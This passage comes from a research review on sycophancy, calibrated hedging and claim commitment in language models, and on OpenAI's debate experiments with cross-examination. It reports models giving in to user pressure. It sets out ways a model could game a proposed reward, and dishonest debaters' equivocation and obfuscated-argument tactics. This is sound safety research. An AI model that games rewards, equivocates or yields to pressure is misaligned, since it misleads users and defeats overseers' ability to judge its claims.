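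A model that resists the user may simply resist everyone. In a further comparison, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy, but it also ignored most of the good advice. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy had the same side effect. If Peter cited a study of hospitals, a model like this might hold on to Joan's bold claim as firmly as if he had only raised his voice. A later part of this report covers training methods that try to separate resisting pressure from ignoring good advice.

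The form of the objection matters as much as its source. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who only disputed the model's answer. How far a model moved in one case was almost unrelated to how far it moved in the other (an average rank correlation of −0.01), so a single sycophancy score would hide the difference. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 percentage points, and a mild challenge moved it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22.

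A model's role in the exchange also matters. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accepted a counterargument more often when a user raised it in reply to them than when they saw both arguments together and had to choose. This suggests that a model facing pushback could easily check itself by setting out its own claim and the objection side by side, as if two other people had made them.

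### Whether the earlier answer is visible

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that the same model can hold to an answer too firmly and also give one up too easily. The researchers asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then passed on advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. Because they controlled the advice, they could make the second model agree, disagree or give no answer. They then asked for a final choice, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx".

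| Gemma 3 12B changed its answer | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |

Seeing its own answer made the model more confident in it, although the answer contained no new information. The model wasn't just copying what it saw, because on a trivially easy task, when the researchers replaced its first answer with a wrong one, it changed the answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when it saw its real answer.

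The model also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take it down to about 37%, and the model would switch. Agreement moved it by about the right amount. Correcting for the boost from seeing its own answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that it still gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight when the answer was visible. They found the same two tendencies in GPT-4o.

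Seeing the reasons behind an answer can help a model keep that answer under pushback more than seeing the answer alone. When Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a correct derivation as its own earlier reply, it dropped the answer 4 to 6 percentage points more often with an objection than without an objection. When they gave it just the result and verdict, the increase was 17 to 32 points. A derivation with an error also made the model less likely to drop a wrong answer under some objections, and the benefit of a correct derivation was unclear on new problems. A commitment record that stores reasons could therefore make a model steadier without making it more accurate.

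### Why debaters hold on and assistants give way

Models can normally see what they wrote earlier in both debates and conversations with users, so this can't explain why they grow more confident in debates but back down when users object. None of these studies compared a debate opponent with a user who makes the same objections. Shapira and colleagues varied the source of a claim but didn't include a rival trying to win.

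Assigned sides are a plausible but untested explanation. Prasad and Nguyen told each model which side to argue, so a debater couldn't concede however badly the debate was going, and could show any doubts only in its bets or in weaker wording. The models in SPINE had no side to defend and could give in at any time. The cooperative debates had no assigned sides either, but they also used different models, questions and measures of confidence. SYCON-Bench combines an assigned position with an objecting user, but its other settings use different questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the assignment. A direct test would raise the same objections to the same claim with the same model, once after assigning it the claim and once after it had reached the claim itself. It would compare the wording of the model's replies as well as its confidence.

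## Training models to hedge accurately and to revise for reasons

Telling a model to preserve certainty removes only part of the distortion, and telling it not to be sycophantic can make it ignore good advice. Some researchers have therefore tried to train models to state a confidence that matches their accuracy, and others have tried to train them to change an answer only when they should.

### Scoring a hedge

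To train a model to hedge accurately, researchers need a mapping from hedging words to probabilities, an outcome to compare each probability with, and a rule for scoring the comparison. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, take their mapping from research on how people interpret hedging words. "Possible" covers probabilities from 40% to 55%, "likely" from 55% to 70% and "very likely" from 80% to 90%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead gives each hedge a distribution of probabilities, based on a group of language models' ratings of how confident it sounds. Both mappings cover certainty but not scope, so "likely" maps to the same probabilities whether the claim is about some firms or all of them.

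The outcome is usually whether the model answered a question correctly. The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. If a model states the probability q, and a is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is (q − a)², and lower is better. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always states q. Its average score is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

The model gets its lowest average penalty, 0.21, by saying 70%. Saying 50% or 90% gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. A scoring rule is called proper if giving the true probability is the best answer. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and a, the average would be 0.7 − 0.4q, and the model would do best by always claiming certainty.

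### Scoring text by what a reader learns from it

Early work on verbal confidence dealt mainly with short answers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended it to whole paragraphs. A model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. The reward is −0.22 if that probability was 80% and −1.61 if it was 20%.

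The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. First, they had it write many paragraphs on each topic, and another model merged these into a summary that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. They then trained Llama to imitate these summaries. In the second step, they used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward, with a small trained model in place of the reader.

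People who read the resulting paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read text from a model trained only for accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. In tests with simulated readers, calibration also improved on science questions and biographies, which the model had not been trained on. Its biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne included phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence" and "I am uncertain whether".

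This approach suits claim strength well because readers respond to the whole text. Overstating a claim's scope can mislead a forecaster as badly as omitting a "may". A vague paragraph also scores poorly because it doesn't help the reader pick out the right answer.

A model can score well on accuracy or calibration for the wrong reasons. Band and colleagues note that a model could appear perfectly calibrated by giving every claim the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. They also found that a model which had completed only the first step wrote more accurate biographies than the one trained for accuracy. They attribute this to the first model's less precise claims, which were easier to get right.

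### Confidence in numbers and in words

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward for reasoning models, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = a − (q − a)².

A calibrated model whose answer has probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p², so it does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating its real confidence. The logarithmic score would be risky in this formula because its penalties have no limit. A model that had a 50% chance of being right and stated that confidence would have an expected reward of about −0.19, while one that gave an obviously wrong answer and stated 0% confidence would get 0.

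They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
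| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but on unfamiliar tasks the model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points.

A quiz question determines what the model must make a claim about, but in an argument the model can choose its claim, and this reward would then favour the motte. On Peter's original figures, a calibrated model's expected reward would be 0.9², or 0.81, for Joan's modest claim and 0.2², or 0.04, for her bold one. Band and colleagues' method has less of this problem because the reader must answer a fixed question whatever the model says.

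Damani and colleagues also trained a model to state its confidence as a number, separately from its answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) and *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise use Brier-style scores to train stated confidence. A model could learn to report 60% confidence in one field and still write an unhedged "is" in its answer.

Eikema and colleagues trained models to express uncertainty in the wording of their answers. For each trivia question, they sampled ten answers from a model and measured how often each answer was consistent with the others. They then added the hedge that matched this rate and trained the model on the hedged answers. The method needs no human labels and leaves the model's choice of answers largely unchanged. For the larger of the two OLMo models they tested, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

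Their measure of faithfulness is 1 when hedges match the model's confidence exactly and 0.5 when they are unrelated to it. Training raised the scores of their three models from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so hedges in ordinary model output are still weak evidence of what the model is unsure about. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues the same goal with reinforcement learning.

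Faithful hedges can still be badly calibrated. If a model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, Eikema and colleagues' method teaches it to say it is certain. When asked who directed Two of Us, a model trained with the method replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The hedge may reflect the model's confidence, but it turns the answer into a denial, and a commitment record would have to treat it as one.

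### Teaching debaters to use each other's confidence

In the betting experiment described earlier, opposing models both became more confident that they would win. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models in a cooperative debate to state better calibrated confidence and to take account of each other's confidence. Five copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The debate lasts five rounds, and the most common final answer wins.

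Their theoretical argument starts from an earlier result. In a simple model where identical agents count each other's answers equally, the expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. Weighting answers by confidence changes this if confident answers are more often right. Suppose two of five agents give the right answer, each with confidence 9 out of 10, and the other three give the same wrong answer, each with confidence 5. The right answer has 40% of the votes but 18 of the 33 confidence points, or 55%.

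Each agent states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers convert this to a value w between 0 and 1, and the main reward is

reward = λ₁ × a + λ₂ × c × [a × log(w) + (1 − a) × log(1 − w)],

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is a scaling constant. They set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 3, so correctness counts for more. In a first stage, the models learned only to state their confidence. Calibration error on hard questions fell from 0.26 to 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5 7B. In a second stage, they practised revising their answers after reading the others.

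The table shows the percentage of questions each method got right. A majority vote takes the most common of five independent answers, with no debate. The models did not train on the last two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen: ordinary debate | Qwen: majority vote | Qwen: trained debate | Llama: ordinary debate | Llama: majority vote | Llama: trained debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
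| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 84.7 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.7 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 69.8 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 72.7 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.9 | 33.5 | 35.0 | 31.6 | 29.0 | 35.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.2 | 88.0 | 91.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 88.2 |

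Ordinary debate usually lost to the vote, but trained debate beat it by about two points on average. Confidence explains only part of that gain. The researchers also trained models to choose the best answer without a reward for confidence. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence reward added about 1.4 points on average.

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, improved accuracy without training the debaters. They corrected each model's stated confidence with a formula fitted to its past answers, then showed the corrected score to the other debater. On MMLU, accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 78.3% to 83.1%. Part of the gain came from how the system settled disagreements, since it now chose the more confident debater's answer instead of picking at random. But the individual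 debaters' final answers also improved, so the confidence scores helped them decide when to switch.

Agreement after a debate is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. If two independent sources each support a yes-or-no answer with 80% confidence, their combined confidence should be about 94%. Debaters who have read each other's arguments aren't independent, and Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, found that combining their confidences this way produced overconfidence. They corrected it by discounting shared evidence. If the second debater had only repeated the first one's evidence, the right figure would still be 80%. Before a model strengthens a claim because others now agree with it, the model should check whether they have added new evidence.

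### Firmness, openness and both together

The model can get a perfect score by never changing its answer if the user in the training conversations is always wrong, as in SPINE, or by always giving in if the user is always right. In either case, it doesn't learn when a change is justified.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested training models to resist persuasion, to accept it, and to balance the two. They had two models discuss trivia questions, with several possible replies at each turn, so the conversations branched. A reply scored a point if it gave the right answer and further points for each right answer later in its branch. They then paired higher-scoring and lower-scoring replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Balanced training used equal numbers of pairs that called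 for resisting and for accepting.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B after another model tried to change its answer.

| Training | It was right and the other model was wrong | It was wrong and the other model was right | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Accept only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resist only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Balanced | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Testing only whether the resist-only model kept its answers would not have revealed its lower starting accuracy. When the researchers asked "Are you sure?", its accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 33 for the untrained model. But its accuracy before the question was 44%, compared with 73% for the untrained model, because some of the training runs had produced models that refused to answer.

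The balanced model may not have learned to weigh arguments. In a smaller Llama model with the same training, the researchers could predict 96% of decisions to switch or stay from the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and the alternative. How confident the two speakers sounded made no significant difference. The model seems to have switched when it gave the other answer a higher probability, which works for trivia it has partly learned but may not help with a new study of hospitals.

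In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to three rounds of persuasion, with questions about academic knowledge and about safety. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B had changed its answer after the third round.

| Training | Knowledge: right answers dropped | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers dropped | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
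| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Balanced training worked well on safety but poorly on knowledge, where the model still gave up almost three-quarters of its right answers. The misleading and corrective messages used the same kinds of appeal, and each began with a claim about what "the correct answer" was, so a model that didn't know the answer would have had trouble telling them apart. One of the seven kinds of message contained no reason, so a model could get credit for accepting a correct answer that someone had merely asserted.

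*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* comes closer to training models to revise for reasons. It uses pressure messages, which contain only the user's opinion, and evidence messages, which contain a reference note. On a fact-checking task, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure made it abandon right answers less often, by 33 percentage points, but evidence also corrected its wrong answers less often, by about 50 points. Training on both kinds of message removed this trade-off for Llama on three of four datasets. The same training succeeded on only one dataset for Qwen3 8B, which already resisted pressure well.

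Many of the same components inside the models drive both behaviours, which may be why training one affects the other. Lee found that the two separate more easily when a model can reason before it answers, so training with full-length replies may help. In the fact-checking experiments, the evidence always pointed to the right answer. A model could therefore pass by accepting every reference note, and the experiments don't show whether it would reject a misleading one.

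### A reward for announced revision

The training methods above reward models for right answers, accurate confidence or justified switches, but they don't penalise a model for changing its claim without saying so. The design below adds that penalty. It combines parts that researchers have tested separately, and nothing above shows that the combination works.

The training data would pair an earlier claim with a later one. Each pair would have labels for certainty, scope, degree and kind of relation, and would include what happened in between and whether the speaker acknowledged a change. Because people often disagree on such labels, most of the data could come from shifts that researchers create themselves. They would take a conversation in which a claim stays the same and edit one turn, such as by changing "some firms in the trial" to "any staff". In another version, the speaker would acknowledge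 the change by adding "I now think this holds more widely, because of the hospital study." Other edits would change the wording but not the strength, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every rewording as a shift.

Tan and colleagues built two training pairs for each round of persuasion, one for the model's reply and one for the answer it gave afterwards. The same structure would work here. The first pair would favour openly revising the claim over saying "All I'm saying is...", and the second would favour keeping to the revised claim when the overtime budget comes up.

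The reward for a reply could be

R = −(f − y)² − s × U − t × T.

- f is the probability that a reader gives to a fixed prediction after reading the reply, such as "The bus depot will get as much done in four days."
- y is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't.
- U is 1 if the claim has changed enough to move the reader's forecast noticeably and the reply doesn't say so. Otherwise it is 0.
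- T is 1 if the reply announces a change that hardly moves the forecast. Otherwise it is 0.
- s and t set the size of the two penalties.

The first term encourages the model to make the right claim, and the second encourages it to admit that the claim has changed. Suppose a model says that any staff will get more done, and Peter objects that no depot took part in the trial. Given the evidence, the prediction has a probability of 0.2. A reader would give it a probability of 0.9 after the bold claim and 0.2 after the modest one. With s at 0.5, the average rewards are as follows.

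| The model's reply | Forecast term | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats the bold claim | −0.65 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Switches to the modest claim without saying so | −0.16 | −0.50 | −0.66 |
| Withdraws the bold claim and states the modest one | −0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Withdraws it, then asserts it again later with no new evidence or acknowledgment | −0.65 | −0.50 | −1.15 |

The last row scores the later reply. If Peter had only repeated his opinion about a well-supported claim, the evidence would be unchanged, and dropping the claim would worsen the forecast. The reward would therefore discourage the model from giving in, even if it did so openly.

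One prediction can't reveal every shift, so the reader would need to make several, including some about causes. The checker should also compare each claim with the last version the model openly adopted. If it compared only with the previous turn, a model could go from "may" to "is" in steps too small for the checker to flag.

Nobody knows the true probability that a four-day week will work in a particular depot, so training could start with invented trials. A simulator would reveal one firm's result at a time, and the right strength for each claim would be known at every turn. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a similar setup, in which an agent writes down its belief before each action and a simulator supplies the exact belief that the evidence supports. The main reward scores the action, and a variant also scores the written belief. The variant is better suited to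 training models to track claim strength, because a model can act sensibly while misreporting its belief.

### How a model could exploit the reward

A model might hedge everything. The forecast term penalises this when the hedging hides real differences in how likely the model's answers are to be right. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 50% on the rest, saying 70% every time would make it look perfectly calibrated and give it an average Brier score of 0.21. Saying 90% on the first half and 50% on the second would lower the score to 0.17. The forecast term wouldn't penalise redundant qualifications, because they don't change the reader's forecast, so the reward might also need a small penalty for length.

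A model can also evade this training by making its first claim vague. If it opens with "A four-day week can help", it can move between the bold and the modest claim without contradicting its words. Scoring the reader's forecast from the first reply onwards would penalize vagueness before anyone objects.

The model could also learn never to revise, particularly if the checker is unreliable. Suppose an honest revision would move the reader's forecast from 0.4 to the correct 0.2, improving the forecast term by 0.04. If the checker misses more than 8% of announcements, the expected penalty exceeds 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, and the model scores better by keeping the old claim. To prevent this, trainers would have to make the penalty smaller for smaller changes and include many cases where the evidence requires a revision.

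Announcements could become empty. Zhu and colleagues' debaters stopped responding to each other and just gave final answers, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree", "but I think" and "convinced". This encourages debaters to mention each other, but a model can produce such phrases without considering anyone's argument. Rewarding "I was wrong" would be worse, because a model could earn the reward by overclaiming first and correcting itself afterwards. In the formula above, an announcement only avoids a penalty, so the model gains most by making the right claim the first time.

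## The OpenAI debate experiments: ambiguity and cross-examination

Rewarding a model for tracking claim strength requires a judge that can tell when a claim has changed. This is hard if the speaker knows far more about the subject than the judge, as an advanced AI system might. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second, equally capable system to find faults in the speaker's argument.

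Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of objections without hearing every argument about beaches and weather, because each debater has chosen their strongest reply. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

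This rule is harsher than the earlier rules for commitments. Under it, Joan would lose the debate for saying "Fair enough, not any staff." Irving and colleagues admit that the rule would be unnatural in a discussion where people learn from each other, but they have fully trained debaters in mind, who would open with their best answer. A debater that is still learning would have a reason to hide its mistakes. One variant in the paper uses a new agent for each statement, so that no agent gains by defending an earlier agent's error. The judge would then have to score every statement separately, which may be much harder than picking a winner.

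### A liar that has to commit

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. Both debaters could see the digit, but the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. In one condition, the liar had to name its digit at the start. In the other, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

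| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's wins, liar free to adapt | Honest debater's wins, liar committed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment helped the honest debater even though the liar could choose any wrong digit. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if it won any of them. But the liar couldn't change digits within a game, so the honest debater could reveal the pixels that were the strongest evidence against that digit.

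It is easy to hold a debater to an answer that is a single digit, but a debater who argues in sentences can keep the same words and change their meaning.

### Physics questions and a ten-minute judge

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI tested debate by having people argue about physics questions. The debaters stood in for advanced AI systems and understood the questions well. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a wrong answer by whatever means worked. The judge found the questions confusing and had at most ten minutes to read the debate. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time.

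The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

In the early debates, debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. These debates didn't work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also frame the problem misleadingly and then make true statements within that framing.

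The researchers therefore had both debaters give their answers and supporting claims at the same time, then object to each other's claims. Each later round dealt with one disputed claim from the round before, until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to settle. The judge was to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater caught in a clear lie lost. This made the judge's task easier, because finding a contradiction takes less expertise than weighing two long arguments about physics.

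The researchers tested these rules mostly by playing debates among themselves and looking for dishonest strategies that defeated them, so their evidence for each repair consists of worked examples rather than a success rate.

### One claim with two readings

The structured debates exposed another problem. Debaters had about 250 characters to explain concepts that the judge had never met, so much of what they said was ambiguous. A dishonest debater could use this to argue for a false conclusion Y in two steps:

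1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

X has two reasonable readings. X1 is true but doesn't imply Y, and X2 implies Y but is false. The debater claims to have meant X1 if the opponent challenges step 1, and X2 if the opponent challenges step 2. Each defence works, but no single reading supports both steps. The researchers compared this to the motte-and-bailey, and Shackel's Troll's Truisms work the same way.

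They illustrated the problem with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater says there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 when challenged on the lower range, and 5 and 7 when challenged on the upper one. The word "between" leaves unclear whether a range includes 5, but the argument fails either way.

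| Ranges that include 5 | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The upper range has one prime, not two |
| Upper only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The lower range has two primes, not three |
| Both | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | The total counts 5 twice |
| Neither | 2, 3 | 7 | Both counts are too high, and the ranges leave out 5 |

Irving and colleagues had used a similar debate about primes to show how debate could work. Alice says how many primes there are in a large range and in each half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob picks a half she got wrong and she divides it again. Eventually they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues' notation shows whether each range includes its endpoints, so every number belongs to exactly one half. The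 human debaters had only the word "between", which can either include or exclude the endpoints.

This case only loosely resembles motte-and-bailey. Joan's bold claim entails her modest one, but the readings of "between 5 and 10" concern different sets of numbers, and neither is a stronger claim. This is closer to equivocation by the definitions used earlier. A model that compared claims only for strength would miss the change in meaning, so a commitment record also needs to store what the important terms mean.

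A debate about floating ice had the same flaw. The dishonest debater argued that when air escaped from a bubble in an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement would increase and water would spill out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone takes up more space below the waterline once the air has gone. But water spills only if the total for ice and air rises, and that total doesn't change. The honest debater had to explain this switch in meaning in very few words to someone new to displacement, and often failed.

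Judges couldn't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters had the same character limit and were ambiguous too. Asking what a word meant could clarify one term that had two meanings, but a complex argument has many of these, and there may not be enough space to define them all.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The researchers' solution was cross-examination, which takes advantage of the fact that software can be copied:

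1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater.
2. Later, the opponent asks the copy what the statement meant. The copy has seen nothing that happened after the statement.
3. The opponent uses the answer to decide which step of the argument to attack.
4. If the debater now gives a different meaning, the opponent quotes the copy's answer to the judge.

The copy must not know about the later debate, because the most convenient meaning depends on which step the opponent attacks. In the primes example, the opponent asked a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using inequality and equals signs. The copy answered greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 is a prime in that range, so the opponent attacked the claim that there were two. If the copy had included 5, the opponent could have attacked the lower count or how the debater added the two counts.

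The floating-ice debater faces the same choice. If the copy says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the opponent attacks the step from the ice's displacement to the spilled water. If the copy says the phrase means the ice and the air, the opponent attacks the claim that the displacement increases.

A debater might try to avoid committing to one reading by answering at random. The opponent can then question several copies of the debater that can't communicate. If each copy chooses one reading 60% of the time and the other 40%, all five of five copies will agree about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). The other 91% of the time, the opponent can show the judge a contradiction.

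The copy could also evade a question, for instance by replying that it is badly framed and has no true or false answer. The opponent can rephrase the question to address the complaint and, if the copy still won't answer, quote the evasion. The debater also can't base an argument on a claim that its copy refused to call true. The researchers expected that any dishonest strategy that defeated cross-examination would probably combine evasion and inconsistency.

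Joan's "any staff" was clear enough that Peter could quote it. Cross-examination would be more useful if she had said, "A four-day week makes staff more productive." Peter could then ask a copy of Joan from before his objection whether she meant bus drivers too. This is impossible with a person, but people can do it with a language model by replaying the conversation up to the original statement and asking the question there. The answer shows how the model would have explained its claim before anyone objected, though the explanation may vary between runs.

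The researchers suggested that human debaters use a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. This would give debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant, so that their teammates would give the same answers.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Irving and colleagues asked which problems debate could solve if the judge could do only fairly quick calculations. The answer is a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a forum post that classifies proposals for overseeing AI, puts debate with cross-examination in the class NEXP. This class contains problems whose correct "yes" answers have proofs, even if the proofs are far too long for anyone to write out. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE and is thought to be larger.

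Cross-examination helps because debaters often need to refer to things that are too big to describe. Suppose a debater makes a false claim about the result of a huge computation. Without cross-examination, the debater can describe the computation's halfway point vaguely, then fill in the details to suit whichever half the opponent challenges. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask copies of the debater about any single detail of the halfway point. The copies have to answer as if the debater had fixed every detail in advance, and the judge needs to look at only a few details.

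This result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge applies the rules without error, and that the honest debater can predict how the opponent's copies will answer. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. The gain from cross-examination is best understood in the same way. In principle, the amount a judge can read need not limit debate, but this doesn't make any particular debate reliable.

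### Attention, false challenges and training

Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time. But the judge still has to understand why two quotations conflict. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. That judge would see Joan's bold claim next to her later remark about overtime only if Peter quoted them together.

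*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how many times a judge has to look at the transcript. For a slightly broader version of PSPACE, the number of looks grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds roughly a fixed number. This is encouraging, but the calculation treats every look as equally easy. In the ice debate, the judge could find the two uses of "displacement" but had difficulty understanding them.

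Honest debaters can also contradict themselves. If each copy of an honest debater gives the usual answer 95% of the time, five copies will disagree in about 23% of cross-examinations. An opponent could make disagreement more likely by asking obscure questions unrelated to the argument. The judge should therefore check whether the disagreement affects a step the debater relied on.

Debaters may also challenge opponents they don't suspect. Under one rule the researchers proposed for human teams, a debater could accuse an opponent of changing a definition. The accuser's partner then had to tell the opponent's definition from one given by the opponent's teammate, and a correct answer won the debate. A team that expected to lose could make a baseless accusation, guess, and win half the time. A workable rule must give such accusations almost no chance of success.

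Training might not converge either. A dishonest debater needs its own copies to agree on a meaning, while its opponent, a copy of the same model, tries to predict that meaning. If the debater always chooses the same meaning, the opponent can predict it, but if it chooses at random, its copies will disagree. The researchers suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one would gain by switching. Irving and colleagues describe another possible cycle, in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, which leaves each vulnerable if the other starts lying again.

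### Arguments too long for either side to check

A dishonest debater can answer every question consistently and still win. By 2020, Barnes and Christiano had found that debaters could make false arguments with a flaw neither side could locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that this is false for at least one range, but to find it they would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a practical amount of time.

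The trick also works outside number theory. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. In standard logic, exactly one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without settling A. The debater can then divide each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

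Cross-examination doesn't help, because no term changes its meaning and every copy can give the same answers. The judge can't reject every long argument, since honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest debater can always say that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano thought that debaters could make obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

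A debater who states the conclusion of a long argument as firmly as its individual steps is also overclaiming, even if every step is worded correctly. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only about 37%.

### Protocols that deal with hidden flaws

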